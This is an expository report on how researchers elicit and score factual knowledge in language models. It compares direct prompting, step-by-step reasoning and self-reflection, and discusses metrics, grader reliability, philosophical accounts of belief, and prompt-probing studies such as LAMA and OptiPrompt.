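# Eliciting what language models know: direct prompting, reasoning and reflection compared

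## What elicitation is and how its results are scored

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on a large body of writing, and its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, come to hold many facts, such as capitals, birth dates and who wrote which book. No one can look these facts up in the weights as one would in a database, so the practical way to find out what a model holds is to ask it, and the answers depend on how one asks.

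*Elicitation* is any procedure for getting a model to state what it knows. With direct prompting, the user asks for the answer without any intermediate text. With reasoning, the model writes intermediate text before it answers. With reflection, the user asks the model to review an answer it has given and revise it if necessary. Whether a model answers correctly can depend on the procedure, even when its weights are the same. This raises the question of whether the longer procedures bring out facts the model had already stored or produce new content that is sometimes true.

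### From probabilities to an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. T is the temperature, a number the user can set. Raising it makes the probabilities of the candidate tokens more even. For example, if three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at T = 1, the most likely one has a probability of 0.66 at T = 0.5 and 0.42 at T = 2.

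Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, which is what the formula tends to as the temperature T approaches zero. It gives nearly the same answer on every run, so *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses a temperature of 0 in all its tests. The alternative is to draw each token at random according to its probability, so repeated requests give different answers. Many experiments also discard the least likely tokens before drawing. A "top-p" of 0.95, for example, keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.

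A correct answer with a probability of 5% will occasionally appear in random samples but never under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding also doesn't always find the answer with the highest total probability. A king's name may begin with "King", his given name or a title, and these openings split the probability of a single answer. A wrong answer with only one usual phrasing can then have the most likely first token, which greedy decoding selects.

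### Closed-book questions

Parametric knowledge means the facts a model can state from its weights alone, without search or supplied documents. A closed-book question is a factual question asked under those conditions. These questions have largely replaced the fill-in-the-blank sentences (cloze tests) that researchers favored from 2019 to 2021.

The best-known set is SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that does not change over time and that two annotators reached independently. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut it to 1,000 questions by removing duplicates, ambiguous items and wrong reference answers. When they gave models search tools, scores on these questions were close to perfect. The answers can therefore be found, and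 a model that fails without these tools has failed to retrieve them from its weights. Another test, FACTS Parametric, only includes answers that Wikipedia supports. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) justifies this by arguing that a model has probably seen such facts in training.

All three question sets are hard by design. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong, and the other two sets were also filtered for difficulty. The tests are therefore much better for comparing strategies than for measuring how much a model knows. A score of 50% does not mean that a model knows half of what there is to know.

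### One question, three prompts

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who was the tenth king of Nepal. The correct answer is Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev, but Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash answered "Jitari Malla" with reasoning switched off. The table shows how the question would be worded under each strategy. The direct and reasoning instructions come from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), and the review instruction comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

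| Strategy | What the user writes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal? Respond only with the answer to the question" | Nothing beyond the answer itself |
| Reasoning | The same question, then "Think step by step. End your response with Answer:" and a slot for the name | More tokens, and more text of the model's own to draw on |
| Reflection | The direct prompt; after the answer, "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation"; then the question again | A second pass over a finished answer |

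Under the direct prompt, the model produces the first token of a name from the question alone. With reasoning, it does more computation before answering, because each extra token requires another run through the network. Each token also becomes part of the input for the ones that follow. In the Nepal example, the reasoning trace (the intermediate text) listed the kings in order, and the model then answered correctly. A tenth name is easier to produce after nine others, but the model wrote that list itself, and such a list may be wrong.

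Reflection, in the strict sense used here, involves no outside feedback. Huang and colleagues call this intrinsic self-correction. In their procedure, the model answers, critiques its answer and then answers again, so one round takes three calls to the model and two rounds take five, compared with one for a direct question. Stav and colleagues use the same three steps for difficult reasoning problems but omit the separate critique for logic puzzles and word games. If the model learns from a search engine, a person or an answer key that it was wrong, the correction no longer comes from the model alone. This is true even if the answer key is used only to decide when to stop revising.

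Reasoning and reflection overlap somewhat. A reasoning trace can contain a draft answer and a check of that draft, and Stav and colleagues suggest that this may be why a separate review adds less for stronger models. Reflection differs in that the model delivers an answer before the review begins.

When researchers popularized step-by-step prompting in 2022, they relied on the wording of the prompt alone to get models to reason. Developers now train most leading models to write a reasoning trace unprompted, and some let the user switch it off or choose an effort level. Calderon and colleagues tested both kinds of model. They switched off the trace in GPT-5 and the Gemini models by setting the reasoning budget to zero, and used the step-by-step prompt to get one from the older GPT-4.1 and from Gemma 3. Switching reasoning on or off does not change a model's weights, so if the same model answers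 correctly with reasoning and wrongly without it, a difference in stored facts cannot be the reason.

Switching reasoning on or off sometimes changes other settings too. For the open model Qwen3-32B, Gekhman and colleagues followed its developers' recommended sampling settings, with a top-p of 0.95 when reasoning is on and 0.8 when it is off. The lower value excludes more of the unlikely tokens, which gives rare correct answers less chance to appear. They used identical settings in both modes for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Effort levels control reasoning even less precisely. When Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, queried Claude Opus 4.6 on 500 subjects at low effort, it returned a reasoning trace for only 60.

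### Accuracy, hallucination and abstention

Wei and colleagues grade each answer to a closed-book question as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An incorrect answer is a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. A response such as "I don't know" is an abstention. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Accuracy among attempted questions excludes abstentions from the denominator, and the two figures can differ widely.

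In tests by Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and answered 19.2% of all questions correctly, or 54.1% of those it attempted. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 96.9% and answered 27.8% of all questions correctly, or 28.7% of those it attempted. Gemini has the higher overall accuracy, but Claude is far more reliable when it answers. The usual compromise is the F-score, the harmonic mean of the two percentages, which is almost the same for both models, at 28.3 for Claude and 28.2 for Gemini.

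Wei and colleagues point out that the F-score still rewards some guessing. They propose giving one point for a correct answer, none for an abstention and −p for a wrong answer. With p = 1, Claude Opus 4 would score about 3 points per hundred questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash about −41. The choice of p is somewhat arbitrary and depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. An elicitation strategy that only makes a model guess more often will raise its accuracy, even if the model recalls facts no more reliably than before.

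### Precision and completeness

A user can also make an open-ended request, such as for everything the model knows about a person. The response is then a list of statements, often written as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Precision is the share of the model's statements that reference evidence supports, and completeness is the share of reference facts that the model states. Most papers call completeness "recall", but this report uses that word only for retrieving a stored fact from the model's weights.

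Giordano and Razniewski built a test of this kind, BeQu, from 10,000 Wikipedia subjects. For each subject, they collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, and extracted an average of about 110 reference triples. They checked the model's triples against passages from these texts, and checked the reference triples against the model's triples. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 84.4% precision and 26.4% completeness.

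The evidence contradicted 6.7% of GPT-5.4's statements and left 8.9% undecided, so the true rate of falsehood is between 6.7% and 15.6% if the judgments are right. Completeness depends on the size of the reference set and on how long a list the model writes. Giordano and Razniewski found that 20 web documents held only 41% of the information in 200. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 23 triples per subject at high effort, which can hardly cover 110 reference triples however much the model knows. Low completeness therefore means that the model left facts unstated, though it may still know them.

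A model abstains here by returning an empty list. The BeQu prompt explicitly allows this, and the test includes 100 invented subjects for which an empty list is the only right response.

### Repeated samples and pass@k

Random sampling makes it possible to ask whether a correct answer is within a model's reach at all. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. One could draw k answers and look, but the result would vary a lot from run to run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimate that is now standard. Draw a larger number n of answers, count the c correct ones, and compute

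pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of k-sized selections that contain only wrong answers, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one right answer. For example, if 2 of 10 samples are correct (n = 10, c = 2) and k = 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 possible selections, of which C(8, 3) = 56 contain only wrong answers. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120 = 0.533. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.2)³ gives 0.488, which Chen and colleagues prove is a biased estimate. The test score is the average over all questions. The estimate assumes independent draws from the same prompt, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that n should be reasonably large relative to k.

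Accuracy on one answer and pass@k can rank two strategies in opposite orders. Suppose strategy A always answers four questions in ten correctly and never answers the other six correctly. Its accuracy and its pass@10 are both 40%, because repeated attempts change nothing. Strategy B has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly, so its accuracy is 30%, but its pass@10 is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Accuracy depends on a strategy's average chance of answering correctly, while pass@k at large k depends mainly on how many questions it has some chance of answering correctly.

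Real models behave this way too. For one small code-writing model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since higher temperatures give more varied samples. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models further by rewarding correct factual answers. The trained models did far better than the originals on a single answer, but most of that difference had disappeared at k = 256.

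A high pass@k is of limited use to someone who wants one answer, because the score doesn't identify which sample is correct. Programmers can find the working program by running tests, but a king's name can't be checked that way. Pass@k also overstates what a model knows when a question has few plausible answers. A model that picks at random among twenty likely years has a pass@100 of 99.4% without knowing which year is right. Gekhman and colleagues address this in one of their two test sets by using only relations with many possible answers, such as the author of a book.

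Calderon and colleagues use a much stricter standard. They sample eight answers at temperature 1 to each of four differently worded questions, and say that a model knows a fact only if more than half of the gradable answers to every question are correct. Three correct answers out of eight would fail that standard but give a pass@8 of 1.

Diversity, which is separate from both, is the number of different valid items or claims that a strategy produces over repeated requests, counting rewordings of the same item as one. It suits requests with many right answers, and the rate at which new items still appear can help estimate how many have not appeared yet.

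### Grading by another model

Experiments of this size produce too many answers for people to read; Calderon and colleagues collected about 4.5 million. Exact text matching is too strict, because it would reject "17th Amendment" where the reference has "Seventeenth Amendment". Researchers therefore usually use a second language model to grade the answers. It receives the question, the reference answer, the response and written rules, and returns a label.

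These graders are good on short answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two. Yang and colleagues found 92% agreement with human annotators on 200 answers. Calderon and colleagues report 98.2% agreement between graders based on Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, although two models can make the same mistake. Open-ended statements are harder to grade. Giordano and Razniewski checked 200 judgments and found that the grader agreed with people 84% of the time on precision and 75% on completeness. Graders thus typically err on a few percent of short answers, up to about 8%, and on about 20% of open-ended ones. The questions also add some error, since Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty.

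Using the same grader for every strategy cancels out grading errors only if the strategies produce answers in a similar style. Haas and colleagues graded the same responses ten times and found that the labels were inconsistent for responses with extra information, approximate numbers or hedging. They rewrote the grading rules to address this. The new rules accept any number from 8,199 to 8,365 when the reference answer is 8,282, and they count a response that lists several candidates without choosing one as not attempted. Reasoning and reflection may well produce more of these hard-to-grade answers than a prompt that asks only for the name.

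The check by Yang and colleagues suggests how large the effect could be. Their grader's only errors were rejecting answers that people judged correct. It agreed with people on 89% of answers before the extra training and 95% after it. If those samples are representative, the grader understated the original models' scores by about 11 points and the trained models' scores by about 5. About 6 points of the measured improvement, which averages about 10, would then come from the grading. The check covered only 200 answers, so the difference could also be due to chance.

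## Theory: when an answer is recalled and when it is newly made

Grading shows whether an answer is correct, but not how the model arrived at it. If a model gives someone's birth year correctly only after a few lines of reasoning, its weights may already have held the year, or the model may have worked it out from other facts or guessed. Whether the reasoning "revealed" or "created" knowledge depends on which of these happened and on how one defines the two words.

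### Four sources of a correct answer

| Source | Example | Where the answer was before the question |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Asked for the capital of France, the model answers "Paris" | In the weights, as the fact (France, capital, Paris) |
| Inference | The weights hold A's birth year, 1950, and the fact that B is five years older. Asked for B's birth year, the model answers "1945" | Nowhere, but the weights held both premises |
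| Guess from general patterns | Asked for the birthplace of an obscure person with a Hungarian name, the model answers "Budapest" | Nowhere; the weights held only a link between such names and that city |
| Leaked cue | The user asks whether a battle took place in 1743 or 1745, and requests a review only if the answer is wrong. The model switches to "1745" | In the user's messages |

In a narrow sense, an answer reveals knowledge only if the model recalls it, because the weights then already stored the answer itself. In a wider sense, an inferred answer also reveals knowledge, since it follows from what the weights stored. A guess is a new statement that does not follow from what they stored, even if the pattern behind it makes the guess better than chance.

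One answer can have several sources. To name the tenth king of Nepal, a model might recall the kings' names in order, list them, and count to the tenth. Listing them may also help it recall a stored fact about who the tenth king was, which would make the counting unnecessary, but the reasoning trace would look the same either way.

### Beliefs a person holds and beliefs a person would form

Philosophers have faced a similar problem with people, who believe far more than they think about at any moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who finds plaid ties hideous but rarely thinks about them. His belief is *occurrent* when he is thinking it and *dispositional* the rest of the time. On the usual view, a dispositional belief is stored in memory until he retrieves it.

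In *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994), the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished beliefs like Harry's from dispositions to believe. Harry already holds his belief and only has to retrieve it. Someone with a disposition to believe something doesn't hold the belief yet, but would form it if they considered the matter. For example, most people have learned that there are eight planets and would agree at once that there are fewer than 37. They probably hadn't stored that second claim, along with one for every other number above eight. Similarly, a stored birth year resembles a dispositional belief, and one that the model can calculate resembles a disposition to believe.

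According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers instead count the claim about 37 planets as an *implicit* belief, because a person can quickly derive it from an explicit one. Quickness is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp boundary between what someone implicitly believes and what they could merely work out. Models have no sharp boundary either. One subtraction is a small step from the stored facts, but a conclusion that takes pages of reasoning is hard to describe as something the model already believed.

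Someone who fails to answer a question may still hold the relevant belief. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, discuss a student, Kate, who has memorized the year of Queen Elizabeth's death for a test. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, she panics and her mind goes blank. She writes "1603", which is correct but feels to her like a guess. Rose and Schaffer argue that she had the belief throughout and that panic masked it, much as careful packing can stop a fragile glass from shattering when struck.

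A model that fails a direct question but succeeds with reasoning could be in Kate's position, with the demand for an immediate answer acting like her panic. But Kate, by stipulation, had studied the date, whereas researchers have to show separately that a model's weights store the fact. Without that evidence, inference or luck could explain the model's success after reasoning just as well.

### Answers constructed when someone asks

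Psychologists have gone further and questioned whether there is always something to retrieve. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences in the process of stating them. In one experiment, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, players considered two bets:

- an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24
- a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5

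Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. Players chose each about equally often, but when they named a minimum selling price, about 88% asked more for the second bet. Even among those who had chosen the first, 87% priced the second higher. If players had taken their answers from one stored ranking, choosing and pricing should have given the same order. Slovic's explanation is that people start from the amount to win when they set a price, and pay more attention to the probabilities when they choose.

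In *Belief Formation Organization and Change*, Wyer (2005) raises the same possibility for beliefs, which may be probability estimates that people compute when they need them.

The analogy between preferences and factual answers is imperfect. A preference may not exist until someone asks for it, but Nepal had a tenth king whether or not anyone asks a model about him. Conflicting answers are also weaker evidence of construction for factual questions, because a model may hold the fact but retrieve it only under some prompts. Slovic applies the theory mainly to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, so by analogy one would expect more construction in answers about obscure people than in answers about capital cities.

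Consistency doesn't prove that an answer was retrieved, either. Economists eventually got rid of these reversals in experimental markets that used repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Such a procedure can make people consistent, so an answer that a model settles on after several rounds of review may not have been there at the start.

Human memory for facts is also partly constructive. *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs* (Frise, 2018) describes experiments in which people studied a list of related words and then wrongly remembered that the word for their common theme was on it. Leading questions can also add details to what a witness recalls. Frise concludes that if a belief requires a matching representation in memory, people have no stored beliefs, because memory keeps fragments and rebuilds the content at retrieval. A standard of "stored" that no human belief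 can meet is also too strict for models. Frise allows that memory may preserve some well-memorized facts unchanged, and these are the closest human counterpart to answers to closed-book questions.

When people retrieve a memory, they can alter what they have stored, whereas a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers. Researchers can therefore ask a model many questions without changing its weights, though what it retrieves still depends on each prompt.

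### When a model's state counts as a belief or as knowledge

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that researchers should look for beliefs inside the model, since the usual ways of measuring them in people don't carry over. An experimenter can pay people for accurate forecasts, for example, but a model can't receive the money and may have no reason to want it. They look for an internal representation of truth, a way for the model to mark a sentence as true or false and use that mark in producing its output. They set four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

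- **Accuracy:** It is mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** It respects logic and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded without a change in meaning.
- **Uniformity:** It works in the same way across subjects, so a method that reads it for cities also works for numbers.
- **Use:** The model relies on it to produce its output, so altering it changes what the model writes.

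High accuracy on one set of sentences is not enough to show that a method detects truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a method that used a model's internal activity to tell true sentences from false ones. On a set of common facts, its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The method had picked up something that was only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

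These requirements help decide whether a model treats a claim as true, but not how it came to do so. A birth year the model has just calculated could meet all four just as well as a stored one. Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open whether beliefs must be stable over time, a requirement that would be more relevant to whether an answer is recalled or constructed.

Knowledge is usually taken to require more than belief, so a lucky guess does not count. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. Three of these definitions lead to different conclusions about a small example in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct is asked about platypuses.

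The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which implies that platypuses are not mammals. On a strict definition, a true belief counts as knowledge only if it is consistent with everything else the model believes, so the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. On a more practical definition, a belief has to support mostly correct predictions about relevant matters, so the model does know it, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right. It also counts as knowledge if knowledge is justified true belief, because the model gave a sound explanation when asked to reason step by step. The strict definition is somewhat harsh, since many people would say that mammals don't lay eggs and still allow for the platypus.

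The definition based on justification makes elicitation methods harder to compare. If a model has to write an explanation to count as knowing something, asking for reasoning may create the justification that turns a belief into knowledge. Fierro and colleagues note that someone must check the steps. Even then, a reasoning trace may reach the right answer by accident, for instance if it leaves out one king, invents another and still puts the right name in tenth place. A fourth definition, which requires the believer to reach the truth because they were aiming at it, would exclude such cases, but the paper treats testing this in a model as an open problem.

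Under the fifth definition, knowledge cannot be broken down into belief and other parts. For a model, this could mean knowing whatever is in its "knowledge bank". If the bank is everything the model can state, knowing a fact is no different from asserting it, so Fierro and colleagues recommend other definitions.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, on whether language models currently know anything. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes; among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. Given this disagreement, reporting which source an answer came from is clearer than arguing over whether the model "knew" it.

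### What computation can add

There is a simple argument that reasoning and reflection can never create knowledge about the world. The model produces its output from its weights, the prompt and the random draws used in sampling. If the prompt and the random draws carry no information about the answer, any information in the output must have come from the weights. In symbols, with F for the fact, W for the weights and O for the output,

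I(F; O) ≤ I(F; W)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality is an instance of the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory: processing data cannot add information about their source. It applies to reasoning traces and reviews because the model produces them from the same ingredients.

Suppose a birth year is equally likely to be any of 16 years, and the weights narrow it down to four equally likely ones. Reasoning then can't raise the chance of a correct answer above 25%. Under the inequality, a model can still make true new statements, for example through a lucky guess, but such guesses can't be right more often than the information in the weights allows.

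Real prompts rarely meet the condition exactly. A question about the tenth king of Nepal, for example, implies that Nepal had at least ten kings.

Even when the condition holds, the argument ignores the work it takes to extract information. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), Xu, Zhao and colleagues define a measure that takes this into account. One first chooses a set V of prediction methods that an observer is able to use. The usable information that X provides about Y is then

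I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average prediction error, measured by log loss, that any method in the set V can achieve given X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest without X. If V contains every possible method, the second minus the first is ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, processing X can increase this difference.

For example, let X be two random bits and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Together the bits determine Y, so they carry one bit of information about it. An observer who can only base predictions on a weighted sum of the two bits can't beat a coin toss with any choice of weights, so the usable information is zero. If someone first writes down whether the bits differ, the same observer can read off the answer, and the usable information rises to one bit even though the total information about Y hasn't changed.

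A written reasoning step can do the same for a model. As Herrmann and Levinstein explain, information in a language model flows only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. If the model works out A's birth year only in its last layers, it has no layers left for subtracting five. Once it has written "1950", every layer can use the year. Reasoning can thus let a model use information already in its weights to reach an answer it could not have given directly.

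Such an answer may also be new to everyone who reads it. Suppose one document in the training data reports that a drug blocks an enzyme, and another reports that this enzyme drives a disease. A model could combine them and propose the drug as a treatment, even if no one had made the connection before. The proposal adds no information to the two documents in the information-theoretic sense, but a doctor could still learn from it.

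### Tests that separate the sources

The most direct test compares how much reasoning helps with facts that are *encoded* in the model and with facts that are not. A fact counts as encoded if a separate test shows that it is in the weights, even if the model doesn't state it when asked. If reasoning helps only with encoded facts, recall is the likely explanation. If it helps as much with other facts, inference, guessing or a leaked cue must be involved. The cleanest version would use a model whose training data the researchers control. They could include A's birth year and the age difference but leave out every mention of B's birth year, so that a correct answer could not be recall. With ordinary models the evidence is less certain, because a test for encoding can miss a fact, as the teacher's question nearly did with Kate.

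To help explain why a reasoning trace works, researchers can replace it with filler text of the same length but no relevant content, such as one phrase repeated many times. The model still performs the extra computation that comes with more tokens. If filler improves accuracy as much as real reasoning does, the content of the trace was unnecessary. If filler doesn't help at all, the content matters, but the model may have used the written facts either as premises or as cues to recall a stored answer.

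Very large samples show whether a strategy makes new answers possible or only makes existing ones more likely. If the right answer turns up a few times in 1,000 direct attempts, the model could already produce it without reasoning. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models. It asked only about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which kept lucky guesses rare. For 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong.

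The weights may still have held some of those facts. For 9% of the questions, a classifier trained on the models' internal activity ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once. Sampling can also miss an answer by chance. An answer with a probability of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 1,000 draws.

A model cannot recall the answer to a question about something that does not exist. Giordano and Razniewski include the "Gulf of Varennes" and the "Valdora Strait" among their invented subjects. If a model describes the Valdora Strait as a body of water, it has inferred this from the name, and any further details must come from general patterns. An empty reply is harder to interpret, because a model may have learned to decline questions about unfamiliar names but still guess freely about real people it barely knows.

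The last test is to ask the same question again. A model should usually repeat a recalled answer, while a guess among many equally likely candidates should vary. This works only if the sampling is random, since greedy decoding repeats guesses too. Giordano and Razniewski ran their main test five times and found little variation in the scores, but a model can get the same score with different statements each time, so the statements themselves must be compared. Rewording the question is a stricter check. Fierro and colleagues point out that a model may complete one sentence about Germany's capital with "Berlin" and an equivalent one with "Hamburg". But an answer that stays the same under every rewording may still be a guess. For example, a model that links Hungarian names to Budapest will give Budapest as the birthplace every time, and will sometimes be right.

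## Direct questions: the effect of wording, context and personas

The wording of a question can determine whether a model states a fact stored in its weights. Researchers first measured this effect on models that couldn't hold a conversation or reason in writing. Those early experiments test the effect of wording cleanly because the model had to answer immediately with a single word.

### Fill-in-the-blank tests

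Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues at Facebook built a test called LAMA, described in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, and for each relation they wrote one sentence with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model ranks about 21,000 words for the blank and scores a point if the right word comes first. The largest part of the test has 34,039 facts from the public database Wikidata, covering 41 relations.

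The best model was BERT-large, an early Google model that reads the words on both sides of a blank. It got 32.3% of these facts right, compared with 22.0% for always giving the most common answer for each relation. It reached 74.5% on capitals, where each subject has one answer, but only 24.3% on relations with many valid answers, such as shared borders.

Petroni and colleagues call such a score a lower bound on what a model knows, because different wording might have brought out more facts. The correct word was among BERT's top ten candidates about 60% of the time. Some misses were hardly errors, such as when BERT-large completed "English bulldog is a subclass of ___" with "dogs" instead of "dog". But lucky answers raise the score. More than half of the native-language facts have the answer "French", so a model can do well on them without knowing anything about the people.

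Fill-in-the-blank questions suit BERT better than today's models, which predict each word from only the text before it. In "Patrick Oboya plays in ___ position", such a model has to fill the blank before it reaches "position". *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) notes that fill-in-the-blank tests can underestimate what these models recall.

### Searching for better sentences

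Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, looked for better prompts in two ways. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and kept the words linking the two. They also paraphrased prompts by translating them into German and back. For each relation, they then chose the prompt that worked best on a separate set of facts.

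The best single wording raised accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1% for BERT-base, the smaller version, and from 32.3% to 39.4% for BERT-large. Weighted combinations of many wordings reached 39.6% and 43.9%. Some relations improved far more than the average, even when only one word changed:

| Original sentence | Replacement | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| x is affiliated with the y religion | x who converted to y | +60.0 |
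| x plays in y position | x plays at y position | +23.2 |
| x is a subclass of y | x is a type of y | +22.7 |
| x was created in y | x was made in y | +10.8 |

If a fact counts as known when at least one wording elicits it, BERT-large reaches 56.1%. Like pass@k, this score also rises when a model makes many different guesses.

Jiang and colleagues also calculated a score that gives every possible answer equal weight, so that common answers don't dominate. Combining wordings raised BERT-base's result on this score only from 22.8% to 26.6%. Some of the better-performing wordings may therefore have made common answers more likely for every subject, without helping the model recall facts about any particular subject.

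### Can a prompt teach the answers?

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested this suspicion. Their own method, OptiPrompt, doesn't look for words at all. A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it, and OptiPrompt adjusts such vectors directly. For each relation it uses about 800 known facts and changes the vectors step by step to reduce

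L = −(1/|D|) Σ log P(o | s, prompt)

Here D is the set of training facts, s is a subject and o is the correct object. L falls as the correct answers become more probable. The model's weights stay fixed, so only the prompt changes.

OptiPrompt scored 48.6% on LAMA with BERT-base, compared with 31.1% for the hand-written sentences. None of the test facts were in the training set. One could conclude that BERT held over half as many facts again as anyone had thought, but only if the improvement came from BERT and not from the training facts. The control experiment separates the two:

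1. Take a network with the same design as BERT and set all its weights to random numbers. It has never processed any text, so it holds no facts.
2. Train a prompt for this network on the same facts and in the same way, leaving the random weights unchanged.
3. Use the trained prompt to ask for the test facts. Any success must come from what the training put into the prompt.

The random network got 19.9% right. On the same questions, the real BERT-base got 50.8%.

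A prompt trained on one set of subjects can help with others because facts follow patterns. In the relation that gives a place's continent, 72% of the answers are "Antarctica", so a prompt that makes the network always answer "Antarctica" is right 72% of the time. Names can also reveal answers. A simple classifier that counted words in the training facts identified 62% of manufacturers in the test, since product names can include the manufacturer, as in Chevrolet Impala and BMW M Coupe. The trained prompt thus works like a cue that was leaked unintentionally.

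A method can score zero in the control and still bias the real model's answers. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for strings of real words, got nothing right with the random network. But with the real BERT, its prompt for the office a person held, "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", produced "bishop" for every person in the test. The wording of an ordinary sentence can also bias the answers. Adding "a" to the end of "has the position of" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, although only 27.3% of the people were bishops.

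BERT may also have recalled facts that the patterns predict, so subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 would not give the share of facts it recalled. Zhong and colleagues instead split the test into "easy" and "hard" facts. A fact is easy if at least one of three programs that learned from the training facts gets it right. The programs are the word-counting classifier, a version of BERT retrained after randomizing all its weights, and another retrained after randomizing only its word vectors. All other facts are hard.

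| Prompt | Easy facts (%) | Hard facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written sentence | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Sentences from Jiang and colleagues | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

OptiPrompt beats the hand-written sentences by 34 points on easy facts and by 9 on hard ones. The gain on hard facts is better evidence that a prompt can improve recall, though these facts may follow patterns that all three programs missed. On the religion relation, one of the paraphrases from Jiang and colleagues raised accuracy from 0.6% to 59.8%. Much of that gain could come from guessing, since always giving the most common religion would have scored 53.7%, but the paraphrase also raised accuracy on the hard facts from 1.4% to 35.6%.

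Two years later, *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, still found it unclear whether optimized prompts do better because they leak new knowledge to the model. It adds that a paraphrase may retrieve more facts simply because it resembles the model's training text. People who write prompts by hand also risk leaking knowledge, to a lesser degree, if they try many wordings on questions with known answers and keep the best one.

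### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

LAMA reads off the word to which the model assigns the highest probability, rather than asking the model a question. With a model that can answer questions, researchers can use either method. After "The keys to the cabinet", they can check whether "are" is more probable than "is", or they can quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. If the model could report its own probabilities perfectly, both methods would give the same result.

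*Prompt-based methods may underestimate large language models' linguistic generalizations* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared asking models questions with reading the probabilities they assign to text, using three of Google's Flan-T5 models and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, pick the more plausible of two last words, judge whether a sentence was good English, and pick the better of two sentences. Reading the probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking. The correlation between the two measures was 0.79 when the prompt was a simple question about the next word, but only about 0.2 when the model had to judge grammar. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability being tested.

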